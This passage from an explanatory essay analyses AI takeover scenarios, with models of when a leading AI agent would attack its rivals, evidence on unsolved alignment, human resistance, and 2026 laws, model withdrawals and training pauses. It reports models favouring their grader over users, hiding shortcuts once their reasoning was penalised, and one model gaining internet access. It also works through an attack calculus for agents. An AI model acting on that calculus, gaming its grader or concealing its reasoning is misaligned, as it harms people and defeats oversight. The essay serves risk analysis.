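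Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule doesn't include how fast the systems develop, because both go through the same development and the time cancels out. Under the rule, even an extremely fast leap would leave several survivors if the rivals were close enough and could defend themselves quickly. Bostrom reached a different conclusion. He imagined a project with a six-month lead, where development takes nine months to reach a crossover point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The rule leaves out this gap in capability because an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model either beats the defence in time or fails, however much more capable the attacker is. They acknowledge that Bostrom's worry could return in a model where relative capability affected the odds.

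Much therefore depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a bank's software has 100 security holes, and the bank and an attacker each have time to find one. The bank fixes the hole it finds, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker found the same one. If the bank had the resources to find and fix 95, the attacker's one discovery would be useless 95% of the time. Larger budgets can therefore shift the advantage from attackers to defenders.

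A leader that could win might still decide not to try. If victory is worth V, leaving the rival alone is worth N and a failed attack is worth F, the leader does better by attacking when its chance of success is above

(N − F)/(V − F).

With V = 100, N = 50 and F = 40, a 17% chance of winning is enough to justify an attack. If other agents would punish a failed attack so severely that F = −100, the leader needs a 75% chance. It also has to defeat every rival. A leader with an independent 95% chance against each would have a 77% chance of beating five rivals and should attack, but with six rivals its chance would fall to 74% and it should not. Uncertainty about who leads also makes attacks less attractive, since an agent that is secretly behind might be destroyed before its own attack is ready. Unreleased models can therefore increase the leader's real advantage while making it harder for any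 agent to know that it is the leader.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are probably safer with many winners than with one. If one system in ten is aligned, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance of an aligned ruler, while a large population would include many aligned agents who could speak up for people. They recognise that people might die in a long war between agents. Their comparison assumes the aligned share stays fixed, but in Lo and Zhao's model competition can reduce that share to zero.

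The rule also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a weaker agent would gain little by making concessions, because the leader could accept them and still attack later. If trade were valuable enough to make the leader keep its word, more agents would survive. The model does not include people as players, so it fits hacking between machines better than a conflict with humanity.

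### The state of alignment

Of the four assumptions, unsolved alignment has some of the strongest support. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

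If the risk is low only because current models lack the capabilities to gain power, it could rise as models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same. It therefore has to be reassessed whenever models gain those capabilities.

Experiments also show that training can pull models away from what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. One would expect this from Christiano's 2019 story, since training rewards high scores from the grader. But the experiment covered a single run, and safety training might have weakened the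 effect.

Training can also make such behaviour harder to see, as Google discovered by accident. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the penalty had made pretending to comply more rewarding than complying.

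Some evidence is encouraging. Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, and it did not. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that current AI systems mostly seem fairly nice, but disagreed about how much this reveals about future systems that far outnumber and outthink people. METR's review gives reason for caution, since weak systems may behave well partly because they can't gain much by behaving badly. Still, if AI systems stayed nice for several more generations, that would be a good reason to revise the assumption.

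Some AI company employees are less optimistic. Axios reports that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their best internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

### Whether people would resist

The fourth assumption looks safe, because people have no prospect of improving themselves as fast as developers improve software. But people could slow the agents down. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios overlook this possibility. He examined Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses, accumulate until society collapses. In both accounts, feedback only reinforces change, as in Kulveit and colleagues' lobbying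 cycle. Jedlička thinks real societies also produce feedback that counteracts change. For example, job losses could anger voters, who then elect a government that limits automation.

Jedlička can draw on many examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Neither revolt stopped the machines for long, but later labour movements changed how societies shared the gains from industry. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and opponents of AI have since held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than weavers were.

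Jedlička expects some people to oppose limits on AI because they would have something to lose, including employees of AI companies, firms that depend on agents and people attached to AI companions. Others may resist AI because they feel that an agent is telling them how to live. Countries also differ in how they regulate markets and protect workers, so disempowerment could advance in one while another reverses it. The most dramatic possibility he describes is a "social singularity", in which people become so convinced that superintelligence is coming that their reaction changes the course of AI before it arrives. A forecast like Christiano's could then help prevent the outcome it predicts.

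This is a serious gap in the two accounts Jedlička criticises, but other scenarios include resistance. In Christiano's 2021 story, audits and penalties teach AI systems to hide their faults, and in one version of Critch's production web, strict countries lose ground to lax ones. Resistance can therefore occur and still fail. Jedlička himself warns that governments might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades, or that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before people rebelled. He doesn't say when any of his mechanisms would become strong enough to decide the outcome.

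### Laws, withdrawals and pauses in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing. The interventions show that a government can still remove a leading model from the market very quickly, but Britain's banks or America's insurers might find such a withdrawal much harder to accept once they cannot work without the model.

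Three American states have chosen slower methods. Their laws, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), apply to large developers.

| Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
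| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

These laws make it easier to find out what developers are doing, and a developer that obeys them doesn't fall behind local rivals, who have to obey them too. But New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's threshold of $500 million, and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. The requirements in the table also apply only to developers, not to the many firms that use their models, so a retailer could replace all its managers with agents without breaking any of them.

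OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. When it resumed, it kept live internet access out of frontier training and introduced a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause led to safeguards that remain in use. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would still be ahead after an 11-day pause, but a three-month pause could erase its lead.

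Officials and company staff took these steps, not the mass movements Jedlička describes. They were responding largely to the dangers of powerful models, and none of the steps was aimed at the slow transfer of decisions to agents. Still, the steps are the kind of opposing feedback that he says gradual scenarios leave out, and they came before most workers had lost anything.

Whether such measures restrain competition or only delay it makes a large difference over time. In the earlier example of compound growth, agents hold half of the world's resources after about 30 years. If a pause stops their growth for one year and it then resumes at the same rate, they reach half after about 31 years. If a tax or a limit on delegation cuts their growth from 20% to 10% a year, they take about 70 years. A pause can still be worth having if people use it to improve alignment or write better rules, which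 is why Christiano wants one. But rivals have to pause too, or the company that pauses will lose customers to them.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Of the measures proposed or adopted in 2026, this comes closest to dealing with the problem in Critch's story, where each board would slow down if the others did. So far it is only a proposal, and a country that signed it could still let its companies treat human oversight as a formality. It would also need China's participation, and China's best downloadable model is ahead of any American one. Erdil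 and Kokotajlo, who disagreed about how soon the danger would come, agreed that anyone who thinks a global treaty is necessary should want the United States to stop antagonising China.
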